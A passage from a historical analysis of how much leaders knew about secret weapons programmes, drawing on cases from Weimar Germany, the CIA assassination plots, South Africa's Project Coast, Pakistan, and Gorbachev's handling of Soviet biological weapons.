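Several American projects between about 1997 and 2001 show how wide a range of weapons work can be labelled legal. Malcolm Dando, a professor of international security at the University of Bradford, described four of them in a Guardian report that Dawn carried in 2002. The CIA tried to copy a Soviet cluster bomb designed to spread germs. The Pentagon had a project to build a germ-weapons plant from materials anyone could buy, to prove that terrorists could do it. The Defence Intelligence Agency looked into engineering a strain of anthrax that would resist antibiotics. A fourth programme made dried, weaponised anthrax spores, officially to test American defences, but allegedly in far larger amounts than the tests required.

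The US government described all four as defensive. Dando and Mark Wheelis, a microbiologist at the University of California, questioned their legality. The BWC's exception for defensive research covers germs, but not equipment designed to deliver them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", which the treaty also bans. Whether a copied bomb falls under that ban depends on whose purpose counts. The engineers who copied it presumably wanted to learn to defend against it, but the Soviet designers had meant it for attack. An official who briefed a president on "testing our defences against a Soviet bomb" would have described the project fairly, and the president might never have realised that he had a legal question to decide.

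The United States also left these projects out of the annual biodefence declarations that BWC members had agreed to make. A White House official who relied on the declarations, like a foreign diplomat, would not have known about the projects. They became public through leaks and press reports.

This falls well short of showing that anyone deceived a president. Dando and Wheelis accused the American government as a whole of secretly undermining a treaty, but their complaint does not settle what the White House knew. Dando also believed that the government had wrecked an arms-control deal, which its allies supported, to keep the research secret. If he was right about the motive, whoever made that decision knew about at least some of the projects.

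### Whether democracies do better

Weimar Germany and the United States were both democracies, so elections don't prevent this kind of concealment. But a democracy gives its leader more information that has not passed through the officials concerned. A newspaper exposed Lohmann's loans, and the government then had to ask the Reichstag for money to repay them. Leaks revealed the US biodefence projects. The Soviet system had no comparable way to expose the truth about Krasnoyarsk, which is why Shevardnadze used the case to argue for openness and a stronger parliament.

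These advantages shrink when the work is secret. Legislators who oversee it in closed sessions depend on briefings from the agency, much as the leader does. In 1927 Marx spoke to the party leaders to make sure they stayed quiet. When the Reichstag discussed the affair, only one deputy, the Communist Ernst Schneller, accused Germany of violating the treaty. He was right about submarine production in Spain, but he added wild claims about a capitalist attack on the Soviet Union, and the serious newspapers did not print his charges.

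Democracies also tend to change leaders more often, and each new leader has to learn what the last one knew. Germany had four chancellors between 1923 and 1927, while Gessler stayed on as defence minister throughout. Each new chancellor depended heavily on what Gessler chose to tell him, and Gessler did not know everything that Lohmann was doing. A dictator who rules for twenty years has longer to discover what is being hidden, though more of the people around him are afraid to tell him. Democratic leaders probably find out sooner on the whole, but these cases suggest that they often learn of hidden programmes from the press.

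### Details and existence

None of these cases shows officials hiding the existence of a large programme from a leader. Lohmann comes closest, but the navy's commander and the defence minister both knew he was spending secret money on forbidden weapons, and he hid only particular projects and loans from them. Everyone in the Soviet leadership could have known there was a radar at Krasnoyarsk. Zaikov's letter to Gorbachev on biological weapons fits the same pattern, since Hoffman faults it for being selective.

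It is harder for officials to hide a whole programme from a leader than to hide one fact about a programme he already knows of. Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, pointed out that complex weapons depend on the coordinated production of many components, so a state that wants to evade a ban has to succeed at many points, while inspectors need to catch it at only a few. Melman had international inspectors in mind, but much the same is true of a leader who investigates his own officials. To hide a whole programme, they would need to keep its payrolls, building sites and suppliers out of his sight for years, and he could summon any of the people involved. To hide one fact, they may only have to agree on how to describe it.

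A leader is therefore most likely to be honestly wrong about specific points, such as what a plant makes or whether a project has really closed. If he denies that his country has a large programme and one is found, he will find it much harder to blame his officials.

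## The view that leaders avoid being told

People who hold this view think that leaders often agree to be kept ignorant, and sometimes help to arrange it. Shevardnadze's remark that Soviet leaders should have taken an interest in who approved the Krasnoyarsk radar suggests that some leaders' ignorance is wilful. Officials who can see that a leader would rather not hear the details don't insist on telling him, and can carry on without the risk that he will say no.

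The leader's consent to being kept uninformed is the hardest part to prove, because officials sometimes withhold information on the assumption that he would want them to, and he may never have asked.

### Plausible denial

The fullest official account of such an arrangement comes from the Church Committee, a US Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 under Senator Frank Church. It examined CIA plots in the 1960s to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo. The plots were not weapons programmes, and no written order banned assassination until 1972. The senators had access to top-secret CIA files and investigated for eight months, according to the National Security Archive (2025), but could not establish what the presidents had authorised.

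The Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975) describes how plausible denial began as a way to hide American involvement from other countries. Officials later extended it inside the government so that the president could deny knowing about an operation. They described operations to him in euphemisms or left things out, and he could pass down his own wishes just as indirectly. From 1955 a committee of four senior officials, known as the Special Group, also stood between him and the operations. It approved covert action, and its chairman usually decided which projects the president had to consider. The senators called this group and its successor "circuit breakers" for presidents.

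The plot to kill Lumumba, the Congo's prime minister in the summer of 1960, grew out of a series of hints. American officials feared he would bring in the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower discussed him with the National Security Council on 18 August. A week later Eisenhower's national security assistant, Gordon Gray, told the Special Group that the president felt very strongly that the situation called for "very straightforward action". The group agreed not to rule out any activity that might help get rid of Lumumba. The next day Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, cabled the agency's station in the Congo that "high quarters" regarded Lumumba's removal as urgent. By late September the CIA had delivered poison to the station, but nobody used it. Lumumba's Congolese enemies killed him some months later, and the senators found no evidence that Americans were involved.

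None of these messages contained an order to kill. Robert Johnson, an official at the August meeting, testified that he had understood Eisenhower to give such an order there. Others who attended did not remember one, and the minutes do not settle whether he gave it. In its *Findings and Conclusions*, the Church Committee judged the evidence strong enough for a reasonable inference that Eisenhower authorised the plot, but too ambiguous for a finding that he did.

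The evidence on Castro was weaker. Two heads of the CIA's clandestine operations disagreed about whether plausible denial meant telling a president obscurely or not telling him at all. Richard Bissell said he had told Dulles "circumlocutiously" about a plot to have gangsters poison Castro, and he assumed that Dulles had told Eisenhower and then Kennedy in the same way. His successor, Richard Helms, testified that plausible denial forbade this and that CIA officers felt they were "hired out to keep those things out of the oval office".

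Officials also interpreted the hints differently. They often talked of "getting rid of" Castro. John McCone, who followed Dulles as director, took such phrases to mean overthrowing Castro's government, but Helms took them as permission to kill him. In 1970 President Nixon put similar pressure on Helms to keep Salvador Allende out of office in Chile. Helms did not take that as permission to kill Allende, because he had already decided there would be no assassinations while he was director.

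Even an objection could be ambiguous. When someone brought up killing Cuban leaders at a meeting in August 1962, McCone, by his own account, immediately made clear that nobody was to discuss or condone it. William Harvey, the CIA officer in charge of the gangster plot, may have been unsure whether McCone objected to assassination or only to putting it in writing.

The Church Committee could not tell whether presidents had authorised the plots and hidden the fact, or whether the CIA had acted without authority. This limits how far the episode supports the third view. It shows that officials shielded presidents from knowledge and thought this was part of their job, but not that any president asked them to. The senators held the presidents responsible anyway, reasoning that they should have known.

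### Project Coast

South Africa ratified the BWC in 1975. Six years later its armed forces began Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological weapons programme that broke the treaty, according to *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002). The programme was tiny compared with the Soviet one. It worked through front companies, including Delta G Scientific, which made a powerful teargas called CR by the ton, and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, which developed poisons that doctors would not be able to trace after death. Roodeplaat's scientists believed that covert units would use these poisons for assassinations. A Roodeplaat list from 1989 included anthrax in cigarettes and botulinum in milk, according to the *Special Investigation into Project Coast* by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid.

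F. W. de Klerk became president that year. In 1990 the project's head, a military doctor named Wouter Basson, briefed him. Basson said the chemical work was mainly on irritants and incapacitants, and claimed that the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war, did not cover them. He said the project was also constantly producing new organisms in order to develop prevention and treatment. De Klerk banned work on lethal agents but allowed work on teargas and incapacitants to continue.

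Gould and Folb found that nobody curbed the biological work at Roodeplaat. By mid-1993 the project had spent 200,000 rand on plans for a plant that could grow germs in much larger quantities, though it never built one. Officials may have disobeyed de Klerk, depending on how he worded his order. In Gould and Folb's chronology, he forbade lethal *chemical* agents in March 1991. If he put it that way, the germ work did not breach his order.

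Basson gave de Klerk a defensive reason for growing germs and, as far as the account of the briefing shows, did not mention the poisons. This looks like deception, but a president who hears that his army is constantly producing new organisms might be expected to ask which ones. De Klerk may simply have accepted the explanation, since the BWC allows defensive research.

De Klerk did more in November 1992, when he appointed General Pierre Steyn to investigate what he called dangerous activities in parts of the armed forces. General Liebenberg, the head of the armed forces, told Steyn, "Don't scratch where it does not itch." Someone broke into Steyn's house and stole his computer, and a car was permanently parked outside to watch him. A month later Steyn reported orally to de Klerk, who ordered 23 officers, including Basson, to take early retirement. Because Steyn wrote nothing down, it is hard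 to know how much de Klerk learned about Project Coast. Basson still attended a meeting of the project's management committee on 31 March 1993, although he may have been working out his notice.

Other writers are less generous to de Klerk. Gould and Folb quote a 1998 book by Batchelor and Willett, who believed that his government negotiated with the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, while trying to weaken it through violence. Batchelor and Willett thought de Klerk was unwilling and unable to control the people responsible. The Mail & Guardian reported that the Truth and Reconciliation Commission found he had not fully disclosed senior officials' part in the bombing of Khotso House, a church headquarters in Johannesburg. That finding is a reason to be cautious if he claims ignorance elsewhere, though the bombing had nothing to do with germ weapons.

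### Oversight by a small committee

A management committee was supposed to supervise Basson. Its members included the head of the armed forces, the senior officers for finance and intelligence, and the surgeon-general, who was formally in charge of the project. The committee usually met once a year, mainly to approve the budget, and its members knew very few details.

Some of the officials overseeing Basson preferred not to know the details. Daniel Knobel, the surgeon-general from 1988, testified that the committee did not want to know which people or countries Basson dealt with, or which foreign bank accounts he used. He had a legitimate reason, since South Africa was under sanctions and foreign banks might have seized the money. But the officials seem to have avoided more information than the sanctions required. Knobel visited Delta G once, on a Sunday, and Roodeplaat twice, after working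 hours. The head of military intelligence from 1989 to 1991 never attended a committee meeting. The external auditor never inspected the facilities and relied on paperwork and Basson's word. When the armed forces' inspector-general asked for an independent audit, Basson advised against it on security grounds, and the committee accepted his advice.

Unlike Knobel, who by his own account had chosen not to know some things, Vice-Admiral Murray tried to find out about the project. He sat on the same committee and had become chief of finance in November 1990. In 1992 he repeatedly asked for the project's contracts and the committee's minutes. Officials told him that the contracts were in a safe somewhere, or that the only person with access to them was abroad. He never received them.

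The Truth and Reconciliation Commission concluded that Basson's superiors had been either ignored or complicit. Nobody at its hearings accepted direct responsibility, and the commission could not determine who held it. It had only four months for the main investigation, in which Gould and Folb both took part, as *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (2000) notes. Their later book is therefore not a fully independent check on the commission's findings.

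A committee like this can reassure a president without informing them. De Klerk could have said truthfully that his most senior officers oversaw the project. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* recommended that soldiers take part in covert activities only if the defence minister and a minister with an unrelated portfolio had both authorised them. The second minister would have less of a stake in the work, and so less reason to avoid learning about it.

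### Benazir Bhutto and Pakistan's bomb

Benazir Bhutto became prime minister of Pakistan in December 1988, when the country's nuclear weapons programme was well advanced. Pakistan had not joined the treaty that bars most countries from building such weapons, but American aid depended on the US president certifying each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. The Pakistani government therefore had good reason to deny having one.

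According to Dawn's *A leaf from history Pakistan's nuclear cat on a hot tin roof*, the army isolated Bhutto from the programme, apparently because it did not want civilians involved. On this account, she then tried to find out more by arranging to meet the head of the atomic energy commission to discuss what Pakistan could do.

The News' *Benazir courted generals in 1988, reveal CIA documents* describes a CIA document of 22 November 1988 that complicates this. Before she took office, Bhutto told Washington that she had promised the generals not to slow the nuclear programme, touch the army's budget or challenge its policy on Afghanistan. By 1990 American intelligence analysts reportedly suspected that she was no longer part of nuclear planning, but did not know whether the army had cut her out or she had chosen to stay away.

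Both could be true. A politician who needs the army's acceptance to govern may agree to be excluded because refusing would gain her nothing. She had promised not to slow the programme, which is different from promising not to ask about it. She knew that it existed, but how much she knew about its details remains uncertain.

### Telling wilful ignorance from deception

A leader's actions after a warning are better evidence of whether he wanted the truth than his denials or a lack of records. A leader who wants the truth can put questions in writing or send an outsider to investigate, as de Klerk did with Steyn in 1992. De Klerk's earlier briefing from Basson is much weaker evidence, because Basson had the most to hide. A leader's failure to ask questions proves little unless he had some reason to ask them.

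The same person can be wilfully ignorant at one point and deceived at another. In May 1961 Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, received documents about the CIA's use of the gangster Sam Giancana against Castro. They referred to "dirty business". The Church Committee found no evidence that he asked what this meant, and called his failure to do so a dereliction of duty. A year later CIA officers told him about a plot to kill Castro but said it was over. It was still going on, and Helms did not correct the false report.

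A leader's reaction on learning the truth can also help to show whether he was deceived or preferred not to know. A leader whose officials lied to him has reason to punish them, but one who wanted to stay ignorant may fear what they would say if he did. According to the CIA officials present when Kennedy learned of the earlier plot, he was annoyed that nobody had consulted him rather than shocked by the attempt. Chancellor Marx's cabinet retired Captain Lohmann on a reduced pension and kept his secret naval work going. De Klerk removed 23 officers, which suggests that he really objected to what he had learned. But a weak leader may be unable to punish anyone, as Bhutto probably was with her generals, and a strong one may pick a scapegoat.

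If a leader benefited from not knowing, that shows only a motive. Bhutto's ignorance would have been useful in dealing with Washington whether she chose it or the army imposed it. How officials expected the leader to react to the truth is more revealing. Officials who deceive a leader usually fear that he would stop the work, while those who shield him tend to think he would approve but would not want to say so. Helms said he had kept quiet partly because the Kennedy administration's aggressive policy on Cuba led him to believe that killing Castro was permissible. That explanation is convenient for an official who has been caught, so it needs support from documents written at the time.

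This evidence suggests that de Klerk was more likely deceived than wilfully ignorant after November 1992. For roughly two years before that, he seems to have relied heavily on what Basson told him.

### Signing a treaty without asking

A leader can sign a ban but keep his country able to break it by leaving the details to officials who want to preserve that ability. South Africa signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 January 1993. In the preceding months, Project Coast's committee had sped up its foreign purchases of chemicals because the treaty would make them harder. That January, the committee also decided that its grenades filled with CR, which the treaty barred from use in war, would comply if the army removed the holders and stored them separately.

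At its March meeting the committee decided that South Africa should deny having chemical weapons until it had finished the CR project. The surgeon-general still had six tons of CR and ten tons of a chemical used to make it. Eugene Louw, the defence minister, supported keeping the stocks secret. Gould and Folb point out that this secrecy did not yet violate the treaty, because states did not have to disclose riot-control agents until the treaty entered into force in 1997. But they cite documents showing an intention to break the treaty's rules on destroying chemical agents.

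De Klerk had allowed work on teargas, so he could have signed sincerely without knowing about any of these plans. As with Yeltsin's decree, judging his honesty correctly would not have revealed what his officials were doing. Inspectors could have told him more, but a leader who wants to stay ignorant has a reason to keep them out even if he knows of nothing to hide, because once they report a violation, he has to stop it or become responsible for it.

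## What Gorbachev knew about Soviet biological weapons

Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union from March 1985 until it broke up in December 1991, and the germ-weapons programme continued throughout. His record offers some support for each of the three views. The evidence is better than for Brezhnev because some of the papers senior officials wrote to each other, and one they wrote to Gorbachev, have survived outside Russia.

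Most of these papers come from Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee official who wrote in 1986 that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty. He collected thousands of pages on arms control and the arms industry. Hoffman obtained them for his book, and they are now at the Hoover Institution at Stanford. They are good evidence of what officials told each other, but weaker evidence of what Gorbachev read. The army or the KGB could also have told him things by other routes.

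### What he could have signed or read before 1989

The most specific claim about what Gorbachev knew in his early years in power comes from Ken Alibek of Biopreparat. In December 1987, in the KGB archive at Biopreparat's headquarters, Alibek read the secret plan for developing germ weapons up to 1990. Alibek and Handelman write that Gorbachev had signed it in his characteristic scrawl. The plan included a 300-million-ruble plant for producing viruses, a military plant near Kirov for viral and bacterial weapons, and a 630-litre reactor for growing smallpox at Vector, a research centre in Siberia. Alibek also says that in 1988 Gorbachev signed a decree to develop mobile production equipment so that weapons production could evade inspectors. If Gorbachev read these documents and they were as plain as Alibek's summary, he knew about both the programme and the plan to hide it.

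Nobody has published either document, and Alibek is the only witness. He is unreliable on dates, and says Gorbachev took office in March 1986, a year after he actually did. Getting a date wrong is a much smaller error than imagining a signature, and Alibek is precise about where he read the plan. But another of his stories casts doubt on how much Gorbachev's signature proves.

In the spring of 1990 Alibek and a colleague drafted a four-paragraph decree to end Biopreparat's offensive work. Their chief, Yury Kalinin, telephoned Gorbachev's office every day for weeks. An assistant complained that dozens of papers were arriving daily and that he did not know how to get Gorbachev to look at this one. On 5 May Kalinin produced the approved decree, which now had an extra paragraph ordering Biopreparat to keep all its facilities ready for further manufacture and development. Gorbachev had therefore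 approved a text that contradicted itself. He may have wanted to end the offensive work while keeping the ability to resume it, or he may not have read the decree closely.

The Katayev papers provide evidence that does not depend on Alibek. According to Leitenberg, Politburo documents show that discussion of the programme had begun by November 1986. The proposal was to destroy the weapons stocks and keep the rest of the programme. The stocks had become a liability because talks on a chemical-weapons treaty had raised the prospect of foreign inspectors. As general secretary of the party, Gorbachev normally chaired the Politburo. He could have missed a discussion or skimmed a paper headed "Special Problems", but if he read the proposal to destroy the stocks, he would almost certainly have learned that they existed.

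Gorbachev could also have learned of the allegation from American publications. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* described the disease agents that the agency believed the Soviet Union had developed for use in war. But Soviet propagandists had been making false accusations of the same kind against the United States since 1949, so he could easily have assumed that the Americans were doing the same and dismissed their claims.

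### Pasechnik's defection

Vladimir Pasechnik directed the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad. Its scientists worked out how to dry germs and mill them into fine powder, and studied how cruise missiles might spread them. In October 1989 Pasechnik went to Paris to visit a French equipment maker and became the first Biopreparat scientist to defect.

Alibek had approved the trip, so he had to help break the news to Kalinin and to Valery Bykov, the medical industry minister. Bykov said he could not keep it from Gorbachev's people in the Kremlin and that Gorbachev might want somebody punished. Kalinin later told Alibek he was safe. Gorbachev had ordered them to do whatever was necessary to protect Biopreparat from further damage, but had not asked for anyone to be disciplined.

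If Alibek and Handelman have this right, Gorbachev knew by the autumn of 1989 that Biopreparat had secrets worth protecting, but not necessarily what they were. Alibek heard of the order second-hand at best, and a leader who thought Biopreparat did legitimate defence work could have given the same order. Even Pasechnik, who had run one of the programme's main institutes, told interviewers that for a long time he had not known his work violated the treaty, according to an obituary in The Guardian (2001). A defector has reasons to say this, but if it is true, Gorbachev, who knew far less about microbiology, could also have misunderstood the work.

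### The dispute of January 1990

Soviet officials expected foreign governments to start asking questions, and they first turned to the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, which they had always blamed on natural causes such as tainted meat. An internal note of 19 December 1989 records a high-level decision to keep to that story, but also hints that the military compound might have been responsible.

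On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry, under Eduard Shevardnadze, sent 15 people a draft resolution for the Central Committee. It proposed telling Western governments that the accident was under investigation, and exchanging some information on biological weapons with the United States. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that no accident had happened at the compound and that an exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's repeated claims never to have had biological weapons. An honest exchange could contradict those claims only if they were false, so in defending them Yazov came close to admitting that the Soviet Union had had such weapons.

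The foreign ministry backed down within a day, when its deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew what he called "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Katayev and another Central Committee staff member also complained that Karpov should not have circulated the draft and had no right to disclose information about biological weapons. They apparently did not dispute that the information was accurate.

As Hoffman describes them, these papers do not record whether Gorbachev took part. If the resolution later reached him, it no longer contained the passage that might have prompted a question. The episode is good evidence that Yazov, the defence minister, was willing to give colleagues a false account in a confidential paper. That makes it more plausible that he would do the same to Gorbachev, but the officials on the foreign ministry's list were rivals in a policy dispute, and he owed them less than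 he owed his leader.

### The protest and Zaikov's letter

When the British and American ambassadors protested in May 1990, they approached Anatoly Chernyayev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, among others. In Alibek and Handelman's account, Chernyayev told them there were three possibilities: their information was wrong, Gorbachev knew about the programme but had not told him, or neither he nor Gorbachev knew. He promised to look into it. Alibek was not there, so the wording is uncertain, but if the story is true, one of Gorbachev's closest aides either did not know which possibility was correct or thought it safe to pretend that he didn't.

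Alibek dates the protest to late 1989 and Leitenberg to mid-March 1990. The papers support 14 May 1990, because Lev Zaikov's letter to Gorbachev followed the next day, and the notes that Shevardnadze's deputy Alexander Bessmertnykh took of the ambassadors' complaint fit that date. If the protest was on 14 May, Gorbachev asked for a written explanation at once, rather than about half a year later, as Alibek's date would imply.

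Zaikov's three-page reply came too fast for anyone to have inspected anything first. In it, he told Gorbachev that by 1985 the military had developed 12 "recipes", meaning germ preparations for use as weapons, "and means for using them". He could hardly have disclosed anything more damaging, because a finished weapon with a way to deliver it is much harder to call defensive than laboratory work on a germ. The number was also roughly right, since Leitenberg counts 13 agents that the Soviet Union had tested by 1990.

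He was much less candid about other things. The figure is for 1985, the year Gorbachev took office, so it leaves out what the programme had added since then, such as the smallpox reactor. Three pages were also far too few to describe 40 to 50 sites or years of work on genetic engineering. A reader could have concluded that the programme was modest and mostly the work of Gorbachev's predecessors.

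Zaikov also suggested to Gorbachev that the United States was doing the same thing, but he had no good evidence for this. That March, according to Alibek, senior officers of the KGB and of military intelligence promised to look for American germ-weapons sites. A few weeks later they reported two, Plum Island, which was a quarantine centre for imported animals, and a weapons plant in Illinois that the Americans had abandoned in the 1950s. Alibek already knew about both, and neither was an active weapons site. Zaikov may not have heard about this meeting. Gorbachev later repeated the claim to Western leaders, saying he had heard that the Americans had such weapons. This is the clearest case in the record of a false report passing from his officials, through him, to a foreign government.

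Zaikov also sent the letter to Shevardnadze, which makes it harder to tell why Gorbachev wanted it. The obvious explanation is that he needed to find out what was going on, but he might have known already and wanted an agreed text that he and his foreign minister could work from. In that case, its omissions were not necessarily meant to fool him. Gorbachev probably wasn't trying to preserve his ability to deny knowledge of the germ-weapons programme, since he asked for a written summary of it.

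### The denials of summer 1990

On 17 May Shevardnadze took US secretary of state James Baker to see a monastery at Zagorsk, outside Moscow. Baker raised the subject in the car, where only two interpreters could hear them, and handed over a paper setting out what the United States knew. Shevardnadze replied that he "didn't think it could be so", but would check. Zaikov had sent him the letter two days before, so Shevardnadze was not telling the truth unless he had yet to read it.

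Baker still believed Shevardnadze. In Frontline's *James Baker*, an interview for American public television, he says that Shevardnadze's word had always been good and that he thinks the military and the intelligence agencies kept the truth from him. He also remembers Shevardnadze later admitting, distressed and embarrassed, that there had been some activity and saying that it would stop. That conversation may have happened, but Baker is vague about the timing, and he places the first conversation in late 1990 or early 1991. Asked whether the truth had been kept from Gorbachev too, he says it is possible but he does not know.

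Gorbachev discussed the matter privately with President George Bush at Camp David on 2 June. He told Western leaders, in this and later conversations, first that he did not know but would find out, and then that the Soviet Union had no such weapons. The first answer was misleading at best, because he had received Zaikov's letter more than two weeks before Camp David. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the programme.

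In July Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper. Officials met in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July to prepare Shevardnadze's answer, so Zaikov, who had briefed Gorbachev, also oversaw what the Americans would be told. A draft survives as *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990). It denies that any current activity breaches the treaty and adds, "We have no biological weapons." It also offers visits to any biological facility the Americans had named and invites American scientists to work there.

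One of the two denials is closer to the truth than the other. Leitenberg says the destruction of the stocks began late in 1989, so by August 1990 an official could have persuaded himself that few or no finished weapons remained. But destroying stocks does not excuse the claim that nobody was breaching the treaty. Alibek says that in December 1990 Vector successfully tested a new smallpox weapon in its explosion chambers. Russia later abandoned this denial. The Spectator (1993) reported that the Russian foreign ministry had confirmed to the United Nations that the work had gone on in Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo, and had said that it ended only with President Yeltsin's decree.

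According to the draft talking points, the political leadership had looked into the country's compliance. The final version adds that the leadership took "special decisions" and that the authorities then received instructions to comply rigorously. This addition may have been padding, or it could refer to the decree of 5 May. If it does, Gorbachev had at least some reason to think he had ordered the violation to end, although the decree's last paragraph undermined the order.

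Shevardnadze seems to have been ashamed of his part. In his memoirs he wrote that Baker might have doubted his honesty because of "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here".

### Karpov and the official reply

The Soviet government also sent a formal answer to the protest. According to Alibek and Handelman, Biopreparat wrote most of it. It stated that the Soviet Union complied fully with the treaty and did all its research for defence, but conceded that outsiders might find some of the work suspicious. Several of the most senior officials, including Yazov and the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, were to sign it before Gorbachev gave final approval. Shevardnadze refused to sign. Kalinin then learned that Karpov's signature would be enough, and sent Alibek to get it.

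Karpov read the paper and told Alibek that he saw a troubled future for him. Alibek protested that he was only the courier. Karpov replied that he knew who Alibek was and what he did, adding, "I know that none of what's written here is true." Then he signed the paper. Alibek says the reply eventually went out under Shevardnadze's name, so the foreign minister either changed his mind or let others use his name. The episode probably took place after 14 May, though Alibek's chronology puts it earlier.

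Nobody had officially told the foreign ministry about the programme, but its staff had worked out that it existed from American complaints and the poor answers to them. At one meeting a department head, Nikita Smidovich, asked about a suspected site at Omutninsk, in the Kirov region. The general in charge of the military programme said the only facilities in the region developed vaccines, and Alibek said Omutninsk made biological pesticides. Smidovich told them he wasn't stupid. Gorbachev could presumably have seen through the story too if he had given it the same attention, but Smidovich's job required him to read the complaints closely, and Gorbachev had many other problems.

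Karpov's signature also shows how officials can mislead a leader without inventing a new lie. Gorbachev would have received a reply that several powerful men had approved, including one from the foreign ministry, which had an interest in good relations with the West. He might reasonably have concluded that the ministry had checked the text and found it accurate, but Karpov had signed it believing it was false.

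### How historians and witnesses read the record

Hoffman is the most cautious of those who have written about the papers. He finds Gorbachev's role before 15 May 1990 unclear, and treats Zaikov's letter as proof that Gorbachev was told some details on that date. He also concludes that the officials were lying to Gorbachev as well as to foreigners.

Leitenberg claims "absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about the programme during the period when he was denying it to Bush, British prime minister Margaret Thatcher and Baker. Nearly all of that period came after Zaikov's letter, and Leitenberg and Hoffman largely agree about it. They differ over the earlier years, where Leitenberg gives more weight to the Politburo discussions that began in 1986. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet biological weapons program*, go further and credit Gorbachev with trying to end the programme,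 which he could hardly have done without knowing about it. The British and American governments never obtained clear evidence that he succeeded.

Alibek gives the strongest version of the view that leaders know, naming Gorbachev as one of only four senior leaders who were "fully aware" of the secret, along with Kryuchkov, Yazov and Zaikov. Alibek was well placed to know what Biopreparat did, but not what Gorbachev understood, because he dealt with the Kremlin through Kalinin and the Military-Industrial Commission. His claim is also hard to reconcile with Zaikov's letter, which gave Gorbachev a slanted account. If Gorbachev was fully aware, Zaikov took a risk, because Gorbachev could have recognised that the account was slanted.

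Gorbachev's own account consists only of denials, which are poor evidence because he had strong reasons to make them whether or not he knew. He was trying to hold the country together through the reunification of Germany, food shortages and the Baltic republics' demands for independence, and by late 1990 he was relying on hardliners in the army and the KGB. An admission would have angered the people whose support he needed and damaged his standing abroad. These pressures would also have made it easier for officials to give him a false report without his noticing.

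### Existence and details, before and after May 1990

Before May 1990 Gorbachev very probably knew that the country had an offensive programme of some kind. The Politburo papers are the best evidence for this, because they don't depend on anyone's memory. Alibek's evidence about the five-year plan, the 1988 decree and Gorbachev's reaction to the defection also supports this, but these are not three separate confirmations, since Alibek reported them all. He also describes a memo in which Kryuchkov urged Gorbachev to close the production lines, but his account of its timing is inconsistent. He places the memo before a meeting in March 1990, yet says it referred to the reply to a protest that did not arrive until May. If the memo could be dated, it would be important, because it would mean that the KGB had told Gorbachev about the production lines independently of the arms industry.

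There is little evidence that Gorbachev knew the details before then. A signed plan would show that the details were available to him, but Alibek's own account of the decree shows that Gorbachev might have taken in very little. The published papers do not establish that he knew how many sites there were, what Biopreparat's civilian cover concealed, or which projects used genetic engineering.

After 15 May, Gorbachev almost certainly knew that the programme existed. He had asked for the letter, and two foreign governments had raised the matter the day before, so it is very unlikely that he did not read it. He might have believed that the programme was nearly over, since the Politburo had discussed destroying the stocks and he had just approved a decree to end offensive work. That belief would make his later denials less dishonest than they look, but it would not excuse his first answer, that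 he did not know. As the Americans kept returning with more information, he also had less and less reason to believe that the work had stopped.

After May 1990 Gorbachev was still poorly informed, and partly misinformed, about the programme's details. The letter was selective, its claim about the United States was baseless, and the official reply he was to approve came from the organisation under suspicion. He knew the programme existed, as the view that leaders know about such programmes would suggest, but deception by officials explains much of his ignorance of its details.

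Wilful ignorance fits less well. Once the ambassadors complained, Gorbachev asked for a written report, which a leader avoiding the truth would try not to do. Wilful ignorance is more plausible for the years before, when he apparently asked for no such report despite American accusations and then a defection. But he may not have asked because he already knew enough, and the papers do not show which explanation is right. He had let the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov take Americans to the Krasnoyarsk radar, but there is no sign that, after the letter, he sent anyone comparable to look at the germ-weapons institutes on his behalf. Yazov and Kalinin were still in their posts the following year. This behaviour fits a leader who did not want to hear more, but it fits equally well one who knew the main facts and felt too weak to act on them.

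### What foreign governments knew

By the spring of 1990 the British and American governments may have known more about parts of the programme than Gorbachev did. Pasechnik had spent months describing it to them, including its work on genetically engineered germs, and they could ask him follow-up questions, which is impossible with a three-page letter. According to Kalinin, Shevardnadze was furious after the protest and went straight to Gorbachev, because he disliked learning from foreigners what his own government was doing.

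Their advantage was recent and incomplete. Before Pasechnik, American intelligence on the subject was poor. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted by FAS, describe it as "meager and often of dubious value" for the 1970s and only slightly better for the 1980s. Even the cause of the Sverdlovsk accident was disputed. The National Security Archive recounts that the American biologist Matthew Meselson doubted his government's explanation, partly because its sources were mostly second-hand and partly because an American professor living in the city at the time had noticed nothing extraordinary. Pasechnik knew the research well but had not worked on production, so much of what he could say about the factories was hearsay.

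Even so, the papers Baker handed over gave Gorbachev an account of the programme from people with no stake in protecting it, which his own system did not provide. He could have compared it with Zaikov's letter and asked about every difference, but it is not known whether he did.

The two governments kept their complaint secret. A former official in the Bush administration told Alibek that they feared a public quarrel would endanger other arms-control agreements and weaken Gorbachev. Shevardnadze had admitted the truth about Krasnoyarsk to the Soviet parliament the previous October, but because of the secrecy, parliament had no chance to question Gorbachev about what Pasechnik had revealed.

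### The closed files

The most useful records would be the Politburo's minutes from November 1986 onwards, held in the Presidential Archive in Moscow, and the files of Gorbachev's office. They could show whether he attended the discussions of the "Special Problems", what papers he had in front of him and what he wrote on them. The files of the Military-Industrial Commission should contain the five-year plan and the 1988 decree, if Alibek remembers them correctly. The Defence Ministry's records would allow historians to check Zaikov's letter line by line, and the KGB's would show whether and when Kryuchkov sent his memo.

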